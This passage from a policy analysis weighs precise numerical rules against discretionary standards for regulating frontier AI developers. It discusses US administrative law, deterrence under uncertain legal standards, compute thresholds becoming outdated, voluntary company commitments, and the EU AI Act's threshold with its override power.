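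A statute requiring frontier developers to use "appropriate" safeguards would probably survive this test. Large developers employ lawyers, and some conduct, such as releasing without safeguards a model known to help build biological weapons, would be inappropriate on any reading. A developer might seek a stricter test by arguing that a model's answers are speech. A fine tied to a classified threshold would be much harder to defend, because even a careful company could not look up the threshold. Executive Order 14409 avoids that problem by imposing no fine.

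A fair notice defense would be odder under SB 53, because OpenAI would have to argue that it lacked notice of what its own framework required. The argument might have some force if the Attorney General adopted a reading that nobody could have foreseen, since OpenAI's position would then somewhat resemble ABC's. But unlike ABC, which could not rewrite the FCC's guidelines, OpenAI can amend its framework whenever it likes.

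### How courts review officials' decisions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court applied this test to the same FCC policy in its 2009 *Fox* decision. An agency that changes its position should ordinarily acknowledge the change and show good reasons for the new policy. The FCC had done both, so it won. It lost in 2012 because those reasons did not entitle it to punish broadcasters for what they had aired under the old policy.

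The Commerce Department would have had trouble meeting this test. For years its advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside its controls, and the June letter departed from them without explanation. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company that receives such a letter is mostly limited to arguing that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

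Federal agencies have also lost some of their power to interpret vague statutes. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had regulated "small electric motors", and the Energy Department interpreted this to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court might decide for itself which definition was more faithful to the statute.

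If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who should define the term, judges could end up defining it. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the task to an agency. But if it authorised the agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

The major questions doctrine limits how much an agency can do with general statutory language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that a decision of such economic and political significance needed clear authorisation from Congress. A developer would make the same argument if the Commerce Department tried to license every new frontier model under existing export law. The doctrine is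 less certain to help against a security order aimed at one company.

National-security powers weaken review in other ways too. A company that the Defense Department excludes under 41 U.S.C. 4713 can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit and only within 60 days. When Anthropic brought such a challenge, the majority gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national-security assessments. According to CCIA, the case also depended heavily on the word "manipulate" in the statute, which the majority took to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier needs no hostile motive to be a supply-chain risk.

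Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that this would apply to any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, saying that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Deference does not always decide the outcome. Judge Lin agreed that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security" (MLex, *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules*, 2026), but struck down the parallel designation, partly because internal documents undercut the official explanation. A court has much less evidence for testing the government's explanation when the supporting record is thin or classified.

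### Deterrence when nobody knows where the line is

Uncertainty about the law affects companies before any lawsuit. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard source on these effects. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), an earlier working paper, sets out the mathematics. They identify two opposing effects. A company that takes too little care may escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply. But each additional precaution lowers the chance that a court will find the company liable, which can give it a reason to take more care than the law should require.

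Suppose a developer can add up to six safeguards, each costing $5 million. With none, it faces a 60% chance of liability, and each safeguard lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. The first would prevent $20 million of harm to the public, the second $12 million, the third $7 million, and the last three $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. Only the first three prevent more harm than they cost, so the developer ought to spend $15 million.

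Under the same vague standard, a developer may spend too much or too little on safeguards, depending on the penalty. If the penalty for a violation is $100 million, each of the six safeguards saves the developer $10 million in expected fines. It will buy all six for $30 million, including three that together cost $15 million and prevent only $6 million of harm. If the penalty is $10 million, each safeguard saves only $1 million, so the developer will buy none, even though the first would have prevented $20 million of harm.

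For a fixed fine like this, Calfee and Craswell derive the best amount, K, as

K = marginal harm ÷ marginal chance of liability

K is the harm prevented by additional care divided by the resulting drop in the chance of liability, with both measured at the level of care that is best for society. At that level, another $5 million of spending prevents $5 million of harm and lowers the chance of liability by 0.1, so K is $50 million. An older rule of thumb divides the total harm by the total chance of punishment. For a fixed fine, that rule is generally correct only when people have just two options, such as whether to commit a murder. Errors by courts need not cancel out, so companies may take too much care even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

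A clearer law would prevent overspending on safeguards, but it would not make a small fine deter violations. Suppose the law plainly required the first three safeguards and the state caught every violator. With a $100 million penalty, the developer would spend exactly $15 million, because the other three safeguards would no longer save it any money. With a $10 million penalty, it would still be cheaper to break the law and pay the fine.

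The model assumes that companies care only about expected costs, but real executives may be more cautious or more reckless. Later work also examines how authorities choose their targets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that more uncertainty hurts companies when worse violations are more likely to attract enforcement. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that less uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions.

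Penalties in AI governance tend to be either very small or very large. Lowering the chance of a single $1 million fine under SB 53 by 10 percentage points is worth $100,000 to a developer, which would not pay for much safety work. If exclusion from government supply chains would cost a company $2 billion, the same reduction is worth $200 million. Vagueness can therefore chill useful activity when the penalty is large, or fail to deter dangerous activity when it is small.

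In the example, whatever lowered the developer's chance of liability also made the public safer. That may not hold when an official has broad discretion, because a developer could also lower its risk of liability by lobbying or by avoiding public criticism of the government. A company that must follow its own framework can lower its risk by hiring a lawyer to make the wording vaguer. Raising the penalty would increase spending on lobbying and lawyers as well as on safety.

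### Selective enforcement

If two developers exceed a compute threshold without publishing the framework the law requires, and the Attorney General sues only one, the unequal treatment is easy to see. Under a standard such as "advanced cyber capabilities", officials can nearly always justify suing only one by pointing to some difference between the two models, and they may be able to keep the evidence for it classified.

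Someone alleging unfair treatment in court usually has to identify a similar case that officials treated differently. The Supreme Court set a demanding version of this test for criminal prosecutions in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Someone challenging the June letter might have cited GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But without a published test of capability, the challenger would have had difficulty proving that the models were comparable.

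Evidence of motive can sometimes make up for the lack of a comparison. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Lin relied on officials' statements about Anthropic in finding that they wanted to make "a public example" of it for its "arrogance". Without such statements, the motive would be harder to prove.

Courts are also reluctant to strike down a vague business regulation merely because officials might abuse it. In *Hoffman Estates*, village officials were unsure which items the law covered and relied heavily on the judgement of police officers. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement but noted that no one could yet show any because the plaintiff, Flipside, had sued before the village enforced the law. The Court added that the village could reduce the risk by adopting more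 detailed regulations. An agency applying a secret standard could similarly reduce the risk by publishing the reasons for its decisions.

A precise rule does not guarantee enforcement either. Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok by 19 January 2025 or see it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. It took no interpretation to see that ByteDance had missed the deadline, but President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban during 2025.

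Courts rarely force officials to enforce a law. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A clear rule makes inaction easier to see, which can embarrass officials. If that is not enough to make them act, someone else needs a right to sue, and SB 53 gives that right only to the Attorney General.

### What holds companies to voluntary promises

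If a voluntary commitment cannot be enforced directly, a company may still keep it to protect its reputation. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline in May, the Midas Project publicized the delay, and xAI published the framework in August. The criticism may have helped prompt publication, but the delay did not obviously damage xAI's business. In *FCC v. Fox*, the Supreme Court recognised that an official finding of wrongdoing can hurt a broadcaster's reputation even without a fine. No official makes such findings about voluntary AI commitments, so customers have to choose between a watchdog's account and the company's.

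Staff can put more immediate pressure on a company, because skilled researchers are scarce and know what happens inside it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The public could not have learned this from OpenAI's documents. His resignation did not get the team its computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

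Employees can also support a company that keeps its promises. Anthropic was excluded after refusing to drop its limits on military use. When it challenged the exclusion, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. A group called Values-Led Investors joined another brief supporting Anthropic.

There is no well-known case of investors forcing an AI developer to keep a safety promise. They showed their influence most clearly when they opposed a company's own oversight board. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff and investors act on their own view of what is good for the company, which may not match what it promised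 the public.

Consumer-protection law comes closest to real enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose promises deceive its customers, even if no law required the company to make them. Snapchat, for example, told users their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them in several ways. It settled with the Commission in 2014 and agreed to 20 years of independent privacy monitoring. California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices may test whether similar arguments work for frontier AI.

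### The steps compared

The table lists these substitutes as the punishments for breaking a voluntary commitment. Its entries describe US law and practice at the end of 2026. Punishment normally comes only after detection, proof and decision, so one weak entry in a column can prevent it even if the others are strong.

| Step | Numerical rule | Executive standard | Voluntary commitment | Commitment made binding by law |
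|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Easy with the developer's records, hard without them | Officials need access to the model or a tip | Outsiders rely on company documents and leaks | Also incident reports and protected whistleblowers |
| Prove | Strong, except close to the threshold | Officials can act before proving anything in court | Nobody can demand evidence | Subpoenas help, but vague promises are hard to prove broken |
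| Decide | A court, slowly but with little to interpret | An official, sometimes within days | The company | A court, which must interpret the company's words |
| Punish | A known fine, which may be too small | Nothing under Order 14409, but severe if officials use other powers | Lost reputation or staff, and sometimes a consumer-protection case | A known fine, plus the cost and publicity of a lawsuit |
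| Review | Ordinary appeal | Limited, especially on national security | None, unless the company deceives customers | Ordinary appeal, with possible disputes over fair notice |

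## How long each design lasts

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on exports of AI chips and model weights, but the rule stayed legally in force for another eighteen months. Durability therefore involves two separate questions: how long a requirement remains law or policy, and how long it serves its intended purpose.

### What happened to the texts

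President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its main duty on developers applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. A company training such a model had to tell the government about it, including how it protected the weights and what its safety tests had found. The order also described the models it covered more loosely, as ones that could pose a "serious risk" to security. President Trump revoked both the threshold and the looser description on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service.

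Biden's Commerce Department had published the Diffusion Rule five days earlier. It sorted countries into tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import, and it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Under Secretary Kessler had instructed officials not to enforce the rule. A regulation formalising the rescission was to follow.

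A year later there was still no such regulation. The web version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". It also found that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit its promise to Congress before it could take effect.

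Some parts of the Diffusion Rule had put older official guidance into writing, so exporters could not be sure which parts still mattered. On 19 November 2026, a new regulation removed most of the rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule had formally lasted seven months longer than Biden's executive order, though officials never enforced its main requirements.

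Trump's order on frontier models nearly failed before it was signed. The White House invited several AI company heads to a signing on 21 May 2026, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing, although the draft already had a clause saying it created no licensing requirement.

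The order Trump signed twelve days later was substantially the same, according to the lobbying firm BGR. It cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The lobbying shortened the access period but left "covered frontier model" undefined. Opponents can bargain down a number of days more easily than a vague term such as "advanced cyber capabilities".

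Company policies change more often. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or a revision about every four months. The first version lasted thirteen months. After the rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic published four more versions in under five months. Anthropic explains each of these changes on its website. Most were small, such as a redrafted threshold for new kinds of biological weapons in May, so counting versions exaggerates how unstable the policy was. The commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund trace to the first version, lasted 29 months, almost twice as long as Biden's executive order.

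| Text | Wording | Time in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, plus a loose definition | 15 months | The next president's signature |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations and limits on chips | 22 months, with its main duties never enforced | A press release, then a new regulation |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | General, with an exception | 29 months | A company rewrite |
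| Commerce's June letter to Anthropic | No published criteria | 18 days | The department withdrew it |
| Executive Order 14409 | An undefined standard | Since June 2026 | Still in force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Since January 2026 | Still in force |

The figure of 10^26 appears in three of these texts, each of which had a different fate. The number of people who had to agree to remove a text mattered more than precise wording, which did not protect Biden's order or the Diffusion Rule. A president can revoke an order alone. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation has to write another one and give reasons, although it can stop enforcing the old one immediately. Changing SB 53 takes a majority in both houses of California's legislature and normally the governor's signature.

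SB 53 is less than a year old, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it will last. Congress could also override it. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but a later Congress may decide differently.

Revoking Biden's order did not eliminate its threshold either. The federal reporting duty that the threshold triggered lasted only fifteen months, but California, New York and Illinois now have the same threshold in their laws. The order had given drafters a ready-made way to define a frontier model.

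### How a number goes out of date

A threshold can stay on the books and stop catching the models its authors had in mind. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Suppose a worrying capability needs 10^26 operations today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A developer will need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to reach it after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The later model is just as dangerous as the first, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 does not cover it.

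The result depends heavily on g. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their uncertainty ranged from a halving every fourteen months (g of about 1.8) to one every five months (about 5.3).

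| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

Algorithmic progress may have sped up since 2023. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before, though larger training runs may explain part of that. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which also fits with fast progress in algorithms.

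However, there is reason to doubt the simple formula. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, capabilities become cheaper for the biggest developers first, and a small group could take longer to reach them than the table suggests.

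If compute efficiency has improved threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 needs about a thirtieth of the compute it would have needed for the same capabilities when Biden signed his order. To cover those capabilities, the order's threshold would now have to be about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024.

Inference also affects how long a training threshold lasts, and the timing of that effect can't be predicted. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), comments sent to advisers on California's AI policy, lists inference among the developments that can make training thresholds obsolete. Suppose, for illustration, that using 100 times as much compute on each answer improves a model as much as ten times the training compute. In the threefold example, a developer could then reach the original capability after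 two years with 1.1 × 10^24 training operations, provided the user paid for the longer reasoning.

Better algorithms lower the cost of a capability for anyone who trains a model, so a legislature could at least plan for them. The gain from inference compute depends on who is using the model. A foreign intelligence service could afford far more of it than a small criminal gang, so no single training threshold fits both. But Arnold and Bernardo point out that, given equal inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. Training compute therefore remains a reasonable way to rank models even when the threshold is set at the wrong level. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they would use it as a first filter, and they would add capability tests.

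Some numerical thresholds become too strict, rather than too lax, as chips improve. The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies applies above a combined processing score of 12 million. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that score. With chips three times as powerful, about 250 would be enough, so the rule would apply to much smaller installations.

The 10^26 threshold can become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time. If the price of computing halves, the $140 million training run described earlier will cost $70 million, and more developers will be able to afford one. A model of that size may be ordinary by then, which would make the law more over-inclusive. SB 53's revenue threshold limits only over-inclusion.

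### Keeping a number current

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Under California's cautious method, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and the legislature decides. Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 in its first report, and legislators pass the change that autumn to take effect in January 2028. By then, another threefold gain in efficiency will have lowered the right figure to 1.1 × 10^25, so the amendment will already be a year out of date when it takes effect.

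A legislature can save time by letting an agency change the number, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. Biden's order similarly used 10^26 only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, which the department was supposed to update regularly. Commerce proposed a reporting regulation in September 2024 that kept the same figure, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

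The usual objection is that an agency with this power will overreach. Officials might apply a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, or regulate many more models. Arnold and Bernardo would limit them with a purpose clause. For example, the clause could restrict updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. They would also fix the dates and procedures for reviews so that companies could plan. But a purpose clause is itself a standard, so somebody has to decide which domains count, and since *Loper Bright* a court would be less inclined to accept the agency's answer.

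Agencies also fail to update numerical thresholds. In 1972 the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It kept that figure for more than fifty years, though it was free to raise it. Prices rose more than sevenfold in that time, so banks had to report transactions worth far less in real terms than those the original rule covered. Arnold and Bernardo worry that state agencies may lack the staff and knowledge to update AI definitions, and they want legislators to fund the updates and assign them to someone competent.

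A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes the law harder to neglect. But it also means that a useful law can lapse because of an unrelated political dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about hacking threats. It expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over government funding, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

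Legislators could attach the expiry date to the threshold instead of the whole law. The threshold might fall by two-thirds each year unless an agency published reasons for choosing another value. If the agency did nothing, the law would become stricter, so companies would have a reason to press for a review. But the legislature would have to guess the rate of future progress. If algorithms improved only 1.8 times a year, the threshold after three years would be about a fifth of what it should be.

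The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a licence makes little sense for a capability that anyone can download. The threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved, without relying on a guess. This addressed only over-inclusion, because the rule had no matching way to cover dangerous models trained with less compute, and nobody learned how well the adjustment worked in practice.

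### Discretion and the people who use it

A phrase such as "advanced cyber capabilities" doesn't need regular updates. It will apply to whichever models are best at hacking in 2029, even if they took little compute to train. But its meaning can also change when the technology hasn't. Officials reportedly chose a state-of-the-art test in August 2026, two months after Trump signed an order that refers to a threshold, and other officials might have chosen a different test.

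Citing the cancelled signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein describe American AI policy as depending on personnel and on whoever spoke to the president last. They think stability will have to come from Congress. Company policy also depends on individuals. For example, Holden Karnofsky's private document on when Anthropic should pause would not bind his successor.

The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. The new president's officials will inherit a classified process for setting the threshold and a precedent for using an export letter to take a model off the market. Unless the full court changes it, they will also inherit the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of when a supplier is a security risk. A future NSA director could lower the threshold without telling the public. A future Commerce Secretary could send a letter to a company whose chief executive had supported the losing candidate.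 Even people who trust the present administration with these powers may not trust its opponents with them.

A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. That would remove the 30-day limit and the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, but most of the government's power would remain, because its powers over exports and procurement come from statutes that only Congress can repeal. A president could therefore revoke the order to escape its limits and still keep those powers.

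Official practice can become precedent. If officials review dozens of models within 30 days each, a successor who takes 90 days will have to explain why, and companies will have planned around the shorter period. Courts also pay some attention to settled practice. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that an agency's reading of a statute may be especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has held it consistently since.

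The June letter is evidence against relying on precedent, since Commerce's long-standing advisory opinions on remote use did not keep Fable online. Precedent also works poorly when decisions are secret, because a developer cannot cite decisions it has never seen.

A settled practice could also expand official power, as Sacks feared in May. Companies that have already built their release schedules around a voluntary review would find a compulsory one easier to accept. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that this could happen, but think the risk is worth taking because the alternative is informal access on terms that officials set case by case. Their argument supports a regular review process better than it supports the export letter, which left the next Commerce Secretary an example of how to use the power but no procedure that limits it.

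## When to write a precise rule, and how to combine it with discretion

Lawmakers can decide how precise to make a requirement partly by how often people will apply it. In Kaplow's comparison, a rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must work out in advance what people should do. A standard usually costs more each time it is used, because people need advice before they act and a court or official must decide afterwards what it required. Drivers speed millions of times a year in much the same way, so it is worth studying a road once and posting a speed limit. Writing a detailed rule for a kind of accident that happens once a decade, and differently each time, would waste money.

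### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose a regulator could spend $10 million on studies and consultations to write a precise rule for releasing frontier models. It could instead require "adequate safeguards", which costs almost nothing to write but adds $1 million in testing, lawyers and officials' time to every decision. Eight developers each release two models a year, so the regulator makes 16 decisions a year. The rule pays for itself after N decisions, where

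N = cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of each decision under the standard

Here N is 10, which takes about seven and a half months to reach. A rule that lasts two years saves $32 million in decision costs, more than three times what it cost to write. A rule that becomes obsolete after six months saves $8 million, which leaves a net loss of $2 million.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold that was right on its first day will be about twice as high as it should be after seven and a half months, when its benefits have only just made up for the work of writing it. A rule about what to put in an incident report could last much longer. The regulator might therefore write precise rules for some parts of a release and leave others to discretion.

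Published decisions can also make a standard cheaper to use. Suppose each decision costs 20% less than the one before, because developers and officials can follow the earlier reasoning. The extra costs are then $1 million, $800,000, $640,000 and so on. Their total stays below $5 million however many models developers release, so the $10 million rule would never pay for itself. If the agency keeps its decisions secret, however, the extra cost of each one stays close to $1 million.

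Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. A rule can be detailed. Instead of setting a single number of operations, the regulator could list thirty hacking tests with a pass mark for each. That would misclassify fewer models, but it would cost more to write and follow.

The worked example leaves out catastrophic harm and the abuse of power, which are what people in AI policy mostly argue about. Suppose a model falls outside the rule but within the standard, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected loss under the rule is $50 million a year, about three times the $16 million that the standard adds in decision costs. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that an official uses the standard to destroy a $5 billion business for political reasons. The expected loss under the standard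 is then also $50 million a year. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and modest changes to either guess affect the comparison far more than the cost of drafting does.

A smaller problem with requiring "adequate" safeguards is that adequacy may depend partly on what better ones would cost, which the developer knows and the regulator usually doesn't. The developer can therefore exaggerate the cost to get an easier requirement. It gains nothing by exaggerating if a rule requires the safeguard whatever it costs.

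### When principles are more certain than rules

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues in *Rules and principles* (2002) that principles can give more certainty than rules where conduct is complex, keeps changing and involves a lot of money. He accepts that rules give more certainty where conduct is simple and stable.

He reasons from what happens after people find a gap in a rule. Suppose a legislature requires biological tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer builds an equally capable model by merging two smaller ones. The legislature adds a rule about merging. Universities complain, so it exempts merging for research, and then it has to define research. By now a good lawyer can find one rule that permits a release, and the regulator can find another that forbids it. Nobody knows which a court will prefer, so the law as a whole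 is unclear even though each rule is clear. A one-sentence duty not to release a model without testing whether it could help someone commit mass murder would have covered the merged model.

Australian nursing homes provide some evidence. A Star Tribune review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody* describes how Australia, after a series of scandals, dropped hundreds of detailed rules, such as a minimum floor area of 80 square feet per resident. Instead, homes had to offer a "homelike environment" and respect residents' privacy and dignity. Regulatory experts were alarmed, but the homes measurably improved.

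John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States to test more directly whether the law was more certain, since better homes alone do not prove that. They found that Australian inspectors using 31 broad standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors using hundreds of specific ones. No one can check hundreds of rules in one visit, so American inspectors concentrated on different parts of the list.

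In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite sets out how a legislature could apply the idea to tax. It would first make a few overarching principles binding on taxpayers, including one against avoidance. It would then write rules, with perhaps a dozen sets for the most common business arrangements, and explain how each set serves the principles. The rules are official examples of what the principles require, and if a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence.

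A frontier AI statute could follow the same pattern. The principle might forbid developers from releasing a model whose dangers they have not adequately tested. One set of rules would cover models that customers use over the internet, and another would cover models whose weights anyone can download. A developer that followed the first set exactly but knew of a danger it had not tested for would still be breaking the law.

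This gives certainty only if the people who apply the principle broadly agree on what it means. Braithwaite expects some judges to go back to treating the rules as decisive, and discusses how to build a shared understanding among judges, practitioners and the wider community. Inspectors and nurses probably shared an understanding of what makes a place homelike. People agree much less about AI. The two federal courts that examined Claude in 2026 disagreed even about how its restrictions worked.

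Australia has tried something similar in its tax law. Greg Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, explained the method for the Australian Treasury and argued that it could make the law more certain, more flexible and less complex. The government introduced the method gradually, in new stand-alone measures and in amendments that did not need extensive rewriting. A later government discussion paper suggested, however, that in many cases a new drafting style would only make the complexity of the underlying policy more apparent.

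### Starting with principles and tightening them

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, but they expect rules to replace many of them as knowledge improves. Laboratory safety shows where that process can lead. American guidelines for handling dangerous microbes even specify where to put the handwashing sinks. Microbiologists could be that specific because they understood how infections spread. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on these guidelines, but nobody understands AI risks well enough to write such detailed rules for AI companies.

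Lawmakers would decide how precise to make each requirement by asking how well people understand the risk, whether a specific behaviour is known to reduce it, how much certainty companies need, and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. Regulators can already specify what kinds of information a developer must report about a model. A requirement to remove dangerous material from training data should stay general for now, because researchers are still learning which data is dangerous.

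At first, a developer might have to keep risks at "an acceptable level" and submit a safety case showing how it had done so. The regulator would accept some cases and reject others. If several developers came to rely on the same biological test, a standards body could write the test into a standard, and the regulator could eventually require it. Technical details would go in standards or regulations, which officials can often change faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

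Nuclear regulation in the United States went in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed rules for reactors, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry they regulated, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

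That makes the proposal depend heavily on the regulator. It partly assumes that judging a company's safety practices is easier than prescribing them, much as a teacher can mark an essay without being able to write it. This is plausible, but a regulator may not see everything it needs to judge. Schuett and colleagues would therefore give regulators investigative powers, suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and call for governments to build expertise urgently. The economist Christopher Decker likewise noted in a 2018 research paper for the UK government that the choice between rules and goals affects what capacity and expertise a regulator needs.

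Britain's Financial Services Authority lacked that capacity when it promoted principles-based regulation of banks in the years before the financial crisis. After a run on Northern Rock in 2007, the Authority's own review found that it had devoted too few resources to supervising the bank. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Detailed rules alone would not have solved the problem, because someone would still have had to check that banks followed them. But broad principles left more for the Authority's limited staff to judge.

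Conditions in the United States are worse in some ways. No agency has the general job of regulating frontier AI. Days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*). If officials keep their reasoning secret, outsiders cannot turn it into better rules, and officials may have little desire to do so themselves because a rule would limit their freedom in the next case.

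Schuett and colleagues also assume that the developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. That is probably true, but Legion LegalTech, a customer, lost its product's underlying model overnight. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. When few people trust the regulator, a legislature has good reason to write more of the requirement itself, even if some of its rules are bad, and to limit what officials may add.

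### The EU's number and the power to override it

The European Union's AI Act combines a precise threshold with limited discretion above and below it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

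A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that can do little except forecast the weather and answer questions about it. The company notifies the Commission and submits its evidence. If the Commission accepts the argument, the over-inclusive threshold places no further burden on the company. Otherwise, the duties apply.

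The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. For example, if a second company used only 8 × 10^24 operations to build a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks, the Commission could designate it. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's performance on benchmarks, its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

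Unlike California's statute, this power reaches models that fall below the number because the developer trimmed the training run or used a better algorithm. But the Commission still has to notice the model. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations has no duty to notify anyone under the presumption, so the power works best against models whose abilities are already public.

Officials still have considerable discretion, since the annex does not assign weights to the factors. But the threshold settles most cases, so officials need to exercise judgement only about unusual models, and developers of other models can count operations. Under Executive Order 14409, developers have no public numerical threshold, so officials' judgement matters for every model.

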